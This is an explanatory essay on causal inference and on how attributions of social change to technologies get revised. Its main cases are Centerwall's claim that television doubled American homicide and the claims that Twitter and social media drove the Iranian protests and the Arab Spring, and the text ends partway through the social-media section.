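# Why early credit and blame for a technology's social effects often reverse later

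## What does it mean to credit or blame a technology for a social change?

When a society changes soon after a new technology spreads, people tend to connect the two. In June 2009, while crowds in Iran protested against a disputed election, The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Iran's Twitter revolution is unique* called Twitter, then a young messaging site, "an agent for historic changes" in the country. In a 1992 paper in *The Journal of the American Medical Association*, the psychiatrist Brandon Centerwall blamed television for about half of American homicides. *Missing Link*, an article in Reason magazine, quotes and disputes the paper. Crediting Twitter and blaming television are both attributions, or claims that a technology caused some part of a social change. Other researchers later challenged both claims. Understanding such disputes requires a few ideas from statistics and economics,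 beginning with what an effect is.

### Effects and counterfactuals

The effect of a technology is the difference between the outcome with it and the counterfactual, which is the outcome the same people or places would have had without it. Centerwall, for example, claimed in The Public Interest (1993) that the United States would have 10,000 fewer homicides each year if nobody had ever developed television. The claim that homicide rose after television arrived is weaker, because it leaves open how much homicide would have risen anyway.

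Nobody ever observes what would have happened without a technology, so researchers have to estimate its effect, usually for groups. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) notes that even the effects drug regulators rely on are nearly always comparisons between populations. A group average doesn't show how an effect is distributed among individuals. *Probability of worthwhile effect of monotone-response treatments* (2026) gives an example. Suppose four people score 1, 2, 3 and 4 without a treatment and 2, 3, 4 and 5 with it, but researchers collected the two sets of scores separately and cannot match them person by person. The average effect is one point, but the scores would be the same whether everyone gained a point or one person went from 1 to 5 and the other three gained nothing. Similarly, a small average harm from a technology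 could be a slight harm to everybody or a grave one to a few.

"Without it" also needs filling in, because people who lack one technology do something else with their time. DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2015), in *Economic and Social Impacts of the Media*, build this into a simple model. People divide their time among activities, and each activity has some direct effect, b, on an outcome such as crime. When one activity becomes more attractive, it draws time away from the rest, and the outcome changes in proportion to

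s × (b − b̄)

where s is the share of time that people already give to the activity and b̄ is the average direct effect of everything they do, weighted by time. The sign depends on the comparison between b and b̄. A violent film might make its audience somewhat more aggressive and still reduce crime that evening, if the same people would otherwise have been getting drunk in a bar.

### One person or a whole society

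Suppose one driver has a phone app that finds the quickest route round a traffic jam and gets home ten minutes early. If every driver in the city has the app, they all turn into the same side street, and perhaps nobody saves any time. The individual effect of a technology is the change in a person's outcome when that person alone gains or loses it. The aggregate effect is the change in the whole society's outcome when everyone has it, including people's reactions and whatever the technology displaces. The extra traffic also affects families on the side street, who may not own a car. This is a spillover, an effect on people who do not use the technology.

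Claims about social change are mostly about aggregate effects, but much of the evidence concerns individuals, and measuring more individuals does not by itself establish an aggregate effect. Researchers could give the app to one driver in each of a thousand cities, find that it saved them ten minutes on average, and still know very little about what would happen in a city where everyone had it.

### What a technology does and what caused an event

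Statisticians treat "Does television make people violent?" and "Did television cause this murder?" as different problems. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) calls the first a question about the effects of causes and the second a question about the causes of effects.

*The Probability of Causation* (2017) gives a simple example. A woman called Ann has a headache and knows of a trial in which 30 per cent of the people who took aspirin recovered, against 12 per cent of those who did not. Those figures are all she needs to decide whether to take aspirin. But if she takes it and recovers, she still can't be certain that the aspirin was the cause, because she might have recovered without it.

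Courts also treat these as separate questions. Dawid and Musio describe a suit in which more than three thousand American women claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, had given them diabetes. The women had to show that the drug can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. The court found the first claim unproven for the three lower doses and arguable only for the highest. In the two test cases, it found that the plaintiffs could not establish that the drug had caused their diabetes.

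Claims that a technology caused a social change can be of either kind. A rise in homicide is the total of many events, so a good estimate of television's effect could in principle be converted into a number of deaths, even if nobody could say which deaths. A revolt is a single event, so evidence that social media generally help protesters to organise would make it more plausible that Twitter mattered in Tehran, but would not show whether that particular revolt would have happened without it.

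### Five ways to estimate a counterfactual

The usual obstacle is a confounder, something else that influences both who gets the technology and the outcome, and so can look like an effect of the technology. Dawid and Musio's example is a doctor who gives one of two treatments mainly to sicker patients. That treatment will look worse even if the two work equally well. *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), a Nobel Prize background paper on that year's economics award, reports that American men with an extra year of schooling earned about 7 per cent more. But people who are good at studying may also be good at working, and might have earned more without the extra year.

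In a **randomised trial**, researchers deal with confounders by deciding by chance who gets the technology, so that the two groups differ only by luck in everything else. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, advise randomising whole schools or hospitals if the technology works on a whole school or hospital at once. If people ignore their assignment, the trial measures only the effect of being offered the technology, which can be much smaller than the effect of using it.

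Researchers cannot randomly assign television to countries, but they can sometimes use a **natural experiment**, in which accident or policy gives some people a technology earlier than others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. DellaVigna and La Ferrara cite research on Brazil, where the Globo network and its soap operas reached different areas in different years. Economists used those differences in timing to estimate the soaps' long-run effect on birth rates. The design fails if the timing was related to the outcome, for instance if a broadcaster went first to cities where families were already getting smaller.

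When there is no comparison group, researchers can use an **interrupted time series**, in which they project the earlier trend forward and compare it with what happened. Wilder and Zhou describe a hypothetical organisation whose results are already improving when it installs a machine learning system. Afterwards, its results are better on average, but worse than if the old trend had continued. The system therefore probably did harm, although a simple before-and-after comparison would make it look like a success.

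An interrupted time series design breaks down when something else changes at the same time. *The Free Caesareans Policy in Low-Income Settings*, a study of a health reform in Mali, lists the main possibilities: a shift in the population, a new way of measuring the outcome, or some other event. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend the method for changes that begin at a clearly defined point in time. Few technologies begin that way; television and the smartphone took years to spread. *Methodological Considerations for Use of Routine Health Information System Data*, which deals with malaria programmes, warns that a long roll-out makes it more plausible that other factors explain the change.

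**Difference-in-differences** adds a comparison group. In an invented example, the town of Ashby gets a new phone app and the town of Millbrook does not. The figures are assaults per 100,000 residents in the year before and the year after the app arrives in Ashby.

| Town | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby (gets the app) | 100 | 140 | +40 |
| Millbrook (no app) | 200 | 260 | +60 |

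Assaults rose by 40 in Ashby, which had the app, and by 60 in Millbrook, where nobody had it. If Ashby would otherwise have had the same rise as Millbrook, its counterfactual figure is 100 + 60 = 160. The actual figure was 140, so the estimated effect is 140 − 160 = −20, which means the app prevented assaults. Someone who looked only at Ashby would see the rise of 40 and blame the app.

The calculation assumes that the two towns would have changed by the same amount without the app (economists call this parallel trends), that nobody in Ashby changed their behaviour before the app arrived, and that the app had no effect on Millbrook (*MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator*, 2026). Parallel trends is the fragile assumption. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) points out that it depends on the scale of measurement. In the invented example, Millbrook's increase of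 60 was also an increase of 30 per cent. If assaults in Ashby would have risen by the same *percentage* without the app, they would have reached 130, and the app caused 10 extra. Nobody can tell from the four numbers which version is right. The two versions would agree if the towns had started at the same level, which is a good reason to pick a comparison town that closely resembles the first. On either version, the before-and-after figure of 40 was much too high.

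The last design uses an **instrumental variable**, which is something that affects whether people adopt a technology but has no other connection with the outcome. For example, a hill might block a television signal, so that 80 per cent of homes on the open side have television but only 50 per cent on the shaded side do, and children on the open side might score 3 points lower on a school test. The hill changed television ownership for only 30 per cent of homes, so the researchers divide −3 by 0.30 and estimate an effect of −10 points in those homes. If the hill also cuts families off from jobs or good schools, the estimate is wrong.

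Even a sound instrument measures an effect only for the people whose behaviour it changed. The Nobel Prize paper illustrates this with schooling. American children born early in the year reach the legal leaving age sooner, and the economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger found that they had less education and lower earnings as adults. They used these differences in birth dates to estimate that an extra year of school raised income by 9 per cent. That figure applies to people who leave school as soon as the law allows, and has little bearing on those who were always going to university. It is also higher than the raw 7 per cent, which shows that correcting for confounders does not always shrink an effect, though it often does.

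### What counts as a reversal

A reversal is a change in the best-supported attribution. It can take five forms, and several of the clearest examples come from outside technology.

Often the effect vanishes or shrinks. In the early 1990s most economists believed that higher minimum wages destroyed jobs. Then New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not, and David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants on both sides of the border. They found no loss of jobs in New Jersey. According to the Nobel Prize paper, later studies found that job losses were small, and well below what economists had once assumed.

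An effect can also be the opposite of what people expected. The studies that DellaVigna and La Ferrara reviewed found that violent films lowered crime in the short run, though many people had expected them to raise it. This was probably because the audience would otherwise have been doing things more likely to lead to crime.

In other cases, the social change is real, but the credit or blame shifts to another cause. Critics of the claim that television increased homicide have proposed other causes, including the baby boom. *Invention of Television as a Cause of Homicide* (Jensen, 2001) proposes changes in people's closest personal relationships.

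Researchers also sometimes dismiss an effect and later restore it. Early work suggested that extra money for schools did little for pupils. But governments may well spend more on schools where pupils are struggling, which would hide any benefit. Card and Krueger avoided this problem by comparing people who lived in the same state but had grown up in different ones. They found that education raised earnings more for people from states with more teachers per pupil.

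Finally, a technology may have an effect on individuals that it doesn't have on society as a whole, as with the traffic app. The original research can be correct, and the mistake is to assume that its result still holds when everyone has the technology.

A study that finds no effect does not always reverse an earlier claim. Suppose early reports blamed an app for a 10 per cent rise in assaults, and a later study estimates no change, with a margin of uncertainty running from a 15 per cent fall to a 15 per cent rise. The original 10 per cent lies inside that range, so the study does not contradict it. A range from −1 to +1 per cent would have made the study a reversal. Partly for this reason, Wilder and Zhou want researchers to work out before a trial begins how small an effect their sample could detect. Concluding that a technology has no effect before the evidence could have shown one is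 as much an error as blaming it too hastily.

As of 2015, DellaVigna and La Ferrara knew of no credible estimate of the effects of long-run exposure to media violence, because violent programmes had been everywhere for so long that researchers could hardly find Americans who had grown up without them. A fall in crime on the weekend when a violent film opens is weak evidence of how watching such films for ten years affects a child.

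## Did television cause the rise in violent crime?

Between 1945 and 1974 the homicide rate among white Americans nearly doubled, and over the same years television spread from a handful of homes to almost all. Many people suspected a connection. Congress held its first hearings on television and violence in 1952, when fewer than a quarter of American households owned a set. Centerwall estimated the size of the suspected effect, using evidence from a country that had no television. He first published his case in a 1989 journal paper, then summarised it for doctors in *Television and Violence* (1992) and for general readers in *Television and Violent Crime* (1993).

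### Three countries, one without television

South Africa did not allow television broadcasting until 1975. The government banned it because Afrikaner leaders expected a national service to fill its schedule with British and American programmes, which would favour English speakers. About two million white South Africans therefore went without television for a quarter of a century after Americans got it, for reasons unrelated to crime.

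Centerwall compared their homicide rate with the rates for white Americans and for Canada, whose population was 97 per cent white in 1951. The figures below are homicides per 100,000 people and come from the 1989 paper. Meyers (1993) passed on long excerpts of that paper to an internet newsgroup in *Re: TV and Movies are Promoting Gun Violence*.

| Population | 1945 | 1974 | Change, 1945–74 | 1983 |
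|---|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 3.0 | 5.8 | +93% | 5.6 |
| Canadians | 1.3 | 2.5 | +92% | 2.4 |
| White South Africans | 2.7 (1943–48) | 2.5 | −7% | 3.9 |

In the United States and Canada, homicide rates took 10 to 15 years to double after television arrived. Centerwall argued that this was because television affects young children, who have to grow up before they commit murders. He looked for the same delay within the United States. White households bought sets about five years before minority households, and white homicide rates began to rise in 1958, four years before minority rates did. Across the nine census regions, the date a region acquired television had a correlation of 0.82 with the date its homicide rate began to rise. By 1983, the white South African homicide rate was 56 per cent above its level in 1974, the last year before television, while the two North American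 rates had stopped rising.

Centerwall also considered other explanations. Income per head grew by 75 per cent in the United States, 124 per cent in Canada and 86 per cent in South Africa, so economic growth could not account for the contrast. Canada had no unrest comparable to the American protests over civil rights and Vietnam, yet its homicide rate doubled too. He also rejected changes in age structure, urbanisation, alcohol, capital punishment and firearms as explanations. He concluded that without television the United States would have 10,000 fewer homicides, 70,000 fewer rapes and 700,000 fewer injurious assaults each year.

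This is much better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it is a difference-in-differences study of only three countries. Canada and the United States are neighbours that share much besides television, so they are hardly independent tests. South Africa is the only control, and anything else that kept its white homicide rate flat would produce the same contrast.

The later rise in South Africa is also less helpful to Centerwall than it looks. It reached 56 per cent within eight years of television's arrival. At the same stage, about eight years after television spread widely in the United States, white American homicide had only just started to increase. If the effect has to wait for children to grow up, much of the South African rise came too early. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2013), in *Television Violence*, points instead to the conflict over apartheid, which was reaching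 its peak. (He also accuses Centerwall of overlooking America's social upheavals. That is unfair, since Centerwall discussed civil unrest and used Canada to argue against it.)

### How a small effect could double the murder rate

Centerwall also needed evidence that television changes individual children. His most striking example was a remote Canadian town that researchers called Notel, where bad reception had kept television out until 1973. Tannis Williams and her colleagues at the University of British Columbia observed 45 first- and second-graders in Notel and two similar towns that already had television, then observed the same children again two years later. Physical aggression had risen by 160 per cent in Notel and had not changed in the other two towns. The observers did not know the purpose of the study, and a new team made the second observations so that memories of a child's earlier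 behaviour could not influence the results.

The study's weakness is its small size. If the researchers divided their sample evenly, they watched fifteen children in Notel, and a few new friendships or feuds could have altered the result. A study of 49 boys in two indigenous communities in Manitoba also found that aggression rose in each community after television reached it. But according to Ferguson, researchers who had already recorded playground behaviour on the island of St Helena found no effect on aggression when satellite television arrived there in 1995.

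Larger studies tended to find much smaller effects than those seen in Notel. The broadcaster NBC paid for one that followed some 2,400 schoolchildren for up to three years. The researchers, three of whom worked for NBC, reported that violent programmes had no effect. Centerwall replied that every independent researcher who examined the data had found an increase of about 5 per cent in average aggressiveness. Other investigators objected that such a small effect could not account for a doubling of homicide.

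Centerwall answered that murderers come from the extreme end of the distribution of aggressiveness. In the mid-1950s about one American in 20,000 committed murder each year. If aggressiveness follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and murderers are the most aggressive 1 in 20,000, they lie at least 3.89 standard deviations above the average. (The standard deviation measures how spread out people are. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of them are within one standard deviation of the average.) Centerwall claimed that if television moved 8 per cent of the population from below-average to above-average aggression, the homicide rate would double.

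Before television, 50 per cent of people are above the average. Afterwards, 58 per cent are above that same level, so the whole curve has moved up by 0.20 standard deviations. The threshold for murder is now 3.69 standard deviations above the new average, and about 1 person in 8,900 is beyond it, so homicide rises by a factor of 2.25.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that television moves everyone by the same amount, including the people who were already the most aggressive. If television made mild children slightly more aggressive and left the others alone, 8 per cent of the population could cross the old average without any increase in murders. The calculation could also underestimate the effect on homicide. *Television and Violent Criminal Behavior* (1986) reported that heavy viewing did not predict violent crime by itself, but did in combination with abuse by a parent. If television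 mainly affects people who are already close to violence, homicide could rise considerably while average aggression hardly changes.

The shape of the curve matters too, and a survey of a few thousand people cannot show whether aggression follows a normal distribution all the way out to 1 person in 20,000. The logistic distribution looks much like the normal one but has thicker tails. If aggression followed a logistic distribution, the same 8 per cent shift would multiply homicide by 0.58/0.42, or 1.38, an increase of 38 per cent rather than 125 per cent.

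The NBC data also do not establish the shift that the argument needs. A 5 per cent rise in average aggressiveness equals 0.20 standard deviations only if the standard deviation is a quarter of the average. If it is half the average, the shift is 0.10 standard deviations, and homicide rises by only 50 per cent, even on a normal curve. Centerwall called the NBC result and the doubling of homicide "two sides of the same coin", but he had shown only that they were compatible. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses a small average effect as trivial, but it is not evidence that television doubled homicide.

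Centerwall also became less careful as his audience grew. In the 1992 article he wrote that all the American and Canadian studies of prolonged childhood exposure had found a positive relationship with aggression, "although not all studies reach statistical significance". He left out this qualification in the equivalent sentence of his 1993 essay.

### Other countries and other causes

If television doubles homicide within fifteen years, it should have done so in other rich countries. In a 1997 book the criminologists Franklin Zimring and Gordon Hawkins examined France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and Ferguson reports that they found no relationship between the introduction of television and violent crime. Other changes might have hidden an effect in one of these countries, but they are less likely to have hidden a doubling in all four. Zimring and Hawkins thought that guns were a far more important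 reason for America's high rate of killing. According to a synopsis of the book on the website of the bookseller Powell's, killers use guns in 70 per cent of cases.

Reason magazine proposes the baby boom as another explanation for the rise in violent crime in the United States and Canada. Young men commit a disproportionate share of murders, and both countries had a surge of births after the war, while South Africa did not. The boom probably doesn't explain the whole rise. In *Unbelievable Stories About Apathy and Altruism*, a chapter of their 2009 book *SuperFreakonomics*, the economist Steven Levitt and the journalist Stephen Dubner estimate that the baby boom and a falling rate of imprisonment together account for less than half of the rise in crime during the 1960s. But the boom makes the national dates much less informative. The first Americans to grow up with television were largely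 baby boomers, so a crime wave that began as they came of age fits either theory.

Jensen tested Centerwall's claim against several other trends at once. Homicide and the spread of television rose together in the American data, but the correlation disappeared when he included other variables, most importantly family breakdown and alcohol use. The results for Canada and South Africa were similar. This seriously weakens the original argument but does not rule out an effect of television. If television contributed to family breakdown, holding family breakdown constant would remove part of television's effect along with the confounding. National time series also contain only one observation per year for each country, which makes it hard to separate several trends that rise together.

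American violent crime peaked in the early 1990s and then fell steeply. Ferguson writes that it eventually returned to the levels of the late 1960s, although television had become no less violent, and he complains that researchers who had cited the rise as evidence dismissed the fall as unimportant. His complaint is reasonable, but the fall is weaker evidence against Centerwall than it seems. Once every generation had grown up with television, any effect it had would add a constant amount to the crime rate, and a later decline would have to come from something else. The decline still shows that violent crime can change enormously without any corresponding change in television, so a large rise can be explained without it.

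### The staggered arrival of television in American cities

Comparing American cities is a better test, because they got television at different times, partly by accident. From 1948 to 1952 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, approved no new stations while it reorganised the radio spectrum. Some places had received signals since the mid-1940s, and others had to wait until the mid-1950s.

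*Impact of the Introduction of Television on Crime in the United States* (Hennigan, Heath and colleagues, 1982) used these differences seven years before Centerwall published his first paper. It compared places where television arrived in 1951 with places where it arrived in 1955. If television increased crime, crime should have risen first in the early group and a few years later in the late one. The study found no consistent effect on violent crime, burglary or car theft. Larceny (theft without force or a break-in) did increase in both groups, in both city and state data.

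Crime shows of the time portrayed larceny much less often than violence, so imitation was an unlikely explanation. Hennigan and colleagues tentatively suggested that advertisements and programmes about comfortable families had made some viewers feel deprived.

The study is strong evidence against a quick effect on violence. It is less relevant to the slow effect Centerwall proposed, because it tested for changes around the time television arrived. A child who first saw television at age five in 1951 was only nine in 1955, when television reached the places that got it late. Hennigan and colleagues (1984) advised caution about the result for violent crime, partly because the crimes that showed no effect were all more serious than larceny. Still, that pattern fits poorly with the bell-curve argument, which predicts the largest proportional increase in the most extreme acts.

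Levitt and Dubner studied the slower effect. They report that cities with early and late television had similar rates of violent crime beforehand, but that by 1970 the rate was twice as high in the early cities. Since those cities could have differed in other ways, they also compared people born in the same city in different years. In a city that got television in 1954, for example, someone born in 1950 spent four more years without it than someone born in 1955. For each extra year of television in the first fifteen years of life, later arrests rose by 4 per cent for property crime and 2 per cent for violent crime. They calculate that television increased property crime by 50 per cent and violent crime by 25 per cent in the 1960s.

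The design is clever and addresses the right period of life, but the estimates come from unpublished research by Levitt and another economist, Matthew Gentzkow. In March 2012, more than two years after the book appeared, *What Went Right?*, a reply to critics on the authors' Freakonomics website, still listed the study as a working paper. The study therefore deserves less weight than peer-reviewed research.

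Even if the numbers are right, they do not support Centerwall's claim. An increase of 25 per cent makes television responsible for a fifth of violent crime (25 out of every 125 offences), whereas he blamed it for half. The crude comparison of cities showed a doubling, and most of that gap must have had other causes if television's whole effect was only 25 per cent. Centerwall's regional evidence was a crude comparison of much the same sort. His claim that television caused half of American homicides does not hold up, because other countries do not fit it, his own data have several other possible explanations, and the most sympathetic later estimate is far smaller.

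### Television, or violent television?

Levitt and Dubner found the largest effect for exposure between birth and age four. They doubt that violence on screen was the problem, because most children that young were not watching violent shows. Reason's *TV or Not TV?* (1993) objected at the time that Centerwall's homicide figures did not concern violent programmes either. Centerwall compared countries with and without television, regardless of what was broadcast. The claim that violent programmes cause violent crime needs separate evidence.

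East Germany offers some evidence. Before reunification, about 85 per cent of East Germans could receive West German television. The rest lived too far from the transmitters or in valleys behind mountains. Western channels carried many American series and showed more violence and sex than East German censors allowed, along with advertising and a great deal of luxury. Friehe, Müller and Neumeier (2018), in *The effect of Western TV on crime*, compared crime in the two areas in the decade after reunification, when everyone could watch the same channels. Areas that had received Western television before reunification had lower rates of violent crime, sex crime and theft; only fraud was higher.

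The two areas look like a fair comparison. In a working paper, Friehe and colleagues (2017) show that the areas had similar population density, employment and savings, and that East Germans could rarely move house by choice. In surveys, 64 per cent of people in the district of Dresden, which lies in one of the valleys, said they never watched West German television, against 5 per cent or fewer in the other districts surveyed. However, people in both areas owned sets and watched them for similar amounts of time, so the study compares one kind of television with another and cannot test the effect of television itself. The uncovered area was also small and lay in two corners of the country. If people there had a harder time after reunification for some other reason, that could look like a benefit of Western programmes. Friehe and colleagues also suggest that viewers of Western television may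 have found it easier to fit in after reunification.

Films allow a test of the short-run effect. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2008) compared assaults in the United States on weekends with large and small audiences for violent films. Between 1995 and 2004, the audience for strongly violent films such as *Hannibal* ranged from almost nobody on some weekends to 12 million people on others. For every million people who watched one, assaults fell by 1.3 per cent that evening and by 1.9 per cent between midnight and six in the morning. Violent films prevented about 1,000 assaults per weekend.

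During the evening, the audience was in the cinema instead of the bar. Assaults probably fell after midnight because the audience had drunk less, and assaults involving alcohol or drugs fell more than others. There was also a hint that violent scenes arouse some aggression. Strongly violent films attract the most violence-prone audiences, so they should have prevented the most assaults, but after midnight they reduced assaults slightly less than mildly violent films did.

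Dahl and DellaVigna found no delayed effect up to three weeks later, but they say their design cannot measure long-run effects. They compare weekends within the same country and the same few years. If a childhood of violent films had made Americans more aggressive, they would have been more aggressive on every weekend, so comparing weekends would not show the effect.

Lindo, Swensen and Waddell (2020) studied longer-term effects in *Persistent Effects of Violent Media Content*. They examined *The Ultimate Fighter*, a hit mixed martial arts show, using its network's earlier popularity in each area as an instrument for how many people there watched the show. Early exposure to the show reduced crime. This is useful evidence that the results for films were not limited to a night at the cinema, though watching one programme about a combat sport is very different from watching violent drama for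 years as a child.

### Children who watched more

Most of the evidence against television comes from psychology. In laboratory experiments, researchers randomly assign people to watch short violent or non-violent clips, and find that aggression rises sharply straight after the violent ones. Random assignment shows that the clips cause the difference, but it is less clear what the difference means outside the laboratory. Researchers can't ethically provoke a serious assault, so they have measured how people blast an opponent with noise, or asked children whether they would like to pop a balloon. Ferguson describes one experiment that compared an exciting boxing match with boats moving down a canal, so boredom could have explained the result. The experiments don't conflict with Dahl and DellaVigna's findings, because the experiments compare watching a violent film with watching a gentle one,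 not with spending the evening drinking.

Studies that follow children for many years come closer to measuring real violence. *Television viewing and aggressive behavior during adolescence and adulthood* (2002) covered 707 people over 17 years and found that those who watched more television were more likely to commit aggressive acts later, after adjustments for earlier aggression, neglect, family income and neighbourhood violence. Pagani, Gilker Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior*, followed 1,945 children in Quebec. The researchers asked parents how often their children watched violent programmes at about the age of four, and asked the children about their own behaviour at fifteen. Boys whose exposure was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.07 standard deviations higher on physical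 aggression. The study found no association for girls.

That is a very small difference, though on Centerwall's assumptions even a shift of 0.07 standard deviations would increase homicide by about a third. A more serious problem is that aggressive children may choose violent programmes, or have parents who let them watch. In Quebec, boys who were already aggressive at eighteen months later watched more violent television, and so did boys who had seen physical aggression at home. These associations were about as strong as the one between violent television and later aggression. Pagani and colleagues adjusted for both factors, but inaccurate measurements could leave the adjustment incomplete.

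A recent German study suggests how misleading this kind of selection can be. In surveys, people who watch a lot of television tend to be less happy and less healthy. But in the late 1980s, some West Germans gained access to commercial channels because nearby transmitters happened to have spare frequencies. Chadi and Hoffmann, in *Television, health, and happiness* (2026), found that these people watched more television, suffered no loss of health and became more satisfied with their lives. The pattern in the surveys probably arose because unhappy people watch more television, not because television makes people unhappy. Chadi and Hoffmann did not study aggression, so the same may or may not be true of it.

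The strongest long-run study may be one from Dunedin, New Zealand, which followed 1,037 people born in 1972 and 1973 and checked court records as well as questioning them. Robertson, McAnally and Hancox (2013) found in *Childhood and Adolescent Television Viewing and Antisocial Behavior in Early Adulthood* that each extra hour of television per weekday between the ages of 5 and 15 was associated with 55 per cent higher odds of a criminal conviction by age 26. The figure fell to 27 per cent after they adjusted for sex, IQ, social class, early behaviour and parental control. For violent convictions, the adjusted figure was 25 per cent, with an uncertainty range from 5 per cent lower odds to 66 per cent higher.

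The Dunedin study's result is consistent with television being harmless, but also with it being as harmful as Centerwall believed. The children watched an average of 2.33 hours per weekday. If the association was entirely causal and applied equally to every hour, that much viewing would raise the odds of a violent conviction by about 68 per cent compared with no television (1.25 to the power of 2.33 is 1.68). At the two ends of the margin of error, the same calculation gives an 11 per cent fall and more than a tripling. The case against Centerwall's estimate therefore has to rest on the evidence from other countries and from the staggered arrival of television. That evidence leaves room for a smaller long-run effect on violence. It also leaves open whether television increased theft. Hennigan and colleagues and Levitt and Dubner both found that it did, but in East Germany the regions with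 the more materialistic television had less theft.

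## Did social media cause the revolts of 2009 to 2011?

Centerwall blamed television for half the murders in the United States about forty years after it entered American homes, but commentators within hours credited Twitter for its role in Iran's protests. In June 2009 Iranians filled the streets of Tehran because they believed the government had rigged a presidential election. *The Dark Side of Internet Freedom*, an extract from a 2011 book by Evgeny Morozov, collects American commentators' reactions. The blogger Andrew Sullivan announced almost at once that the revolution would be "twittered", and soon called Twitter "the critical tool for organizing the resistance in Iran". A Wall Street Journal reporter went further, making the counterfactual claim that the revolution would not happen without Twitter.

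The American government seemed to agree. Twitter had planned to go offline for 90 minutes of maintenance during the Iranian daytime, and the State Department asked it to wait. NDN's *More on the State Department and Social Media* quotes a New York Times account in which Jared Cohen, a 27-year-old official, emailed the request to one of Twitter's founders. According to Lawrence Journal-World's *Twitter stayed online for chaos*, officials wanted information to keep flowing out of Iran, and wanted Iranians to have a way to communicate if other channels closed. The request gave supporters of the theory only weak evidence, because it shows what people in Washington believed about Twitter, and they were following events from much the same distance as Sullivan.

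The next claims crediting social media were about the Arab Spring, and they came with data. In December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials mistreated him, and protests spread across the country and then the region. Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, fled on 14 January 2011, and Egypt's, Hosni Mubarak, resigned four weeks later. In *Opening Closed Regimes*, Howard, Duffy and colleagues (2011) announced the first evidence "confirming social media's critical role" in the uprisings. They had analysed more than three million tweets, along with Tunisian blogs and Egyptian political websites. In the week before Mubarak resigned, tweets about political change in Egypt rose from 2,300 a day to 230,000. The share of Tunisian blogs discussing Ben Ali's leadership rose from 5 per cent to 20 per cent in the month before he fell.

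These figures would look much the same if social media had made no difference, because people write about a revolution while it is happening. The 20 per cent figure comes from the day Ben Ali left, four weeks after the protests began. Howard and colleagues also found that talk of revolution often increased just before a mass protest, but people will discuss a planned march the day before it happens whether or not the discussion persuades anyone to attend. They acknowledged that it can be difficult to tell whether online conversation drives protest or protest drives online conversation.

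### Counting accounts and clicks

By then the story about Iran had already been discredited. Sysomos, a Canadian software company, counted 19,235 Twitter users in Iran after the election, up from 8,654 in mid-May, according to The National's *How Twitter is being used in Iran*. Garber's *Study* (2009), in the Columbia Journalism Review, cited a calculation that Twitter users made up 0.027 per cent of the population. Even this was probably too high, because Sysomos took users' locations from their profiles, according to freedom4persia (2009), a blog that reposted the analysis, and thousands of foreigners had set their location to Tehran after the election (Garber, 2009). The May count, taken before foreigners had any reason to do this, works out at about 0.012 per cent of Iranians, or one person in 8,000.

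The journalist Golnaz Esfandiari then looked at who was tweeting. *There Was No Twitter Revolution Inside Iran* (Sides, 2010) quotes her report that three prominent accounts commenting on events in Tehran were run by people in the United States, Turkey and Switzerland. The one in Switzerland specialised in urging people to "take to the streets". Opposition activists told Esfandiari that they had publicised protests by text message, email and blog, but that word of mouth had mattered far more than anything else. Sullivan's own blog, The Dish, reproduced this passage in *The Limits Of Twitter* (2010), so his readers got the correction from him within a year.

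Twitter had too few users in Iran for most of the marchers to have learned about the protests directly from it. The user count alone doesn't rule out that a few hundred organisers used the site and then phoned their friends. The activists' testimony is better evidence on that point, and together with the user count it makes a strong case against Twitter's role in Iran. They are much weaker evidence against the role of the internet in general, since the same activists mentioned email and blogs.

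Other critics argued that social media could not produce a revolt anywhere. In *Small Change*, a New Yorker essay, Gladwell (2010) compared online campaigns with the American civil rights movement. The four students who began the 1960 sit-in at a segregated lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, were close friends. In 1964 hundreds of people volunteered to register black voters in Mississippi, at real risk to their lives, and about a quarter dropped out. The sociologist Doug McAdam found that those who stayed were no more committed to the cause than those who left, but were far more likely to have close friends who were also going. Gladwell concluded that dangerous activism depends on strong ties, while Facebook and Twitter provide weak ones. He added that challenging a powerful opponent takes discipline and hierarchy, which online networks lack.

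McAdam's finding is useful, but it concerns people who had already volunteered and does little to explain how a movement finds volunteers. Greensboro shows that a protest movement can grow without social media, but not that social media add nothing. Gladwell also cites a Facebook group for Darfur whose 1.28 million members had given an average of nine cents each. The group's effect on donations is the difference between that amount and what the same people would have given without the group, which for many of them may have been nothing.

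In Dissent magazine in autumn 2009, Morozov made a different argument, that social media could hurt protesters. Iran's opposition had planned its marches carefully, he wrote, and would have been foolish to discuss them where the secret services could read the messages. The services could also learn from Facebook who knew whom, information that regimes had once needed torture to obtain. Foreign sympathisers who attacked Iranian government websites also slowed the internet for the whole country, so protesters had trouble uploading their videos.

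*Blogs and Bullets II* (Aday, Farrell and colleagues, 2012) was the most careful sceptical study of social media's role in the Arab Spring. Deen Freelon, a member of the team, had also worked on the 2011 study with Howard. Most research had counted what people wrote, but Aday and colleagues wanted to know who was reading. They used data from bit.ly, a service that shortens web addresses to fit into a tweet and records the country of most people who click. They examined 44,805 links tweeted with the main hashtags (topic labels) of four uprisings.

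| Uprising | Clicks | Share from outside the Middle East and North Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 5,453,008 | 75% |
| Libya | 3,204,635 | 88% |
| Tunisia | 514,367 | 83% |
| Bahrain | 265,928 | 55% |

Aday and colleagues compared the new media to a megaphone because they carried news of the protests to the rest of the world. Foreign attention might have helped the protesters, for example by making a government more reluctant to shoot them. But help from foreign attention is not what most people mean by a Twitter revolution.

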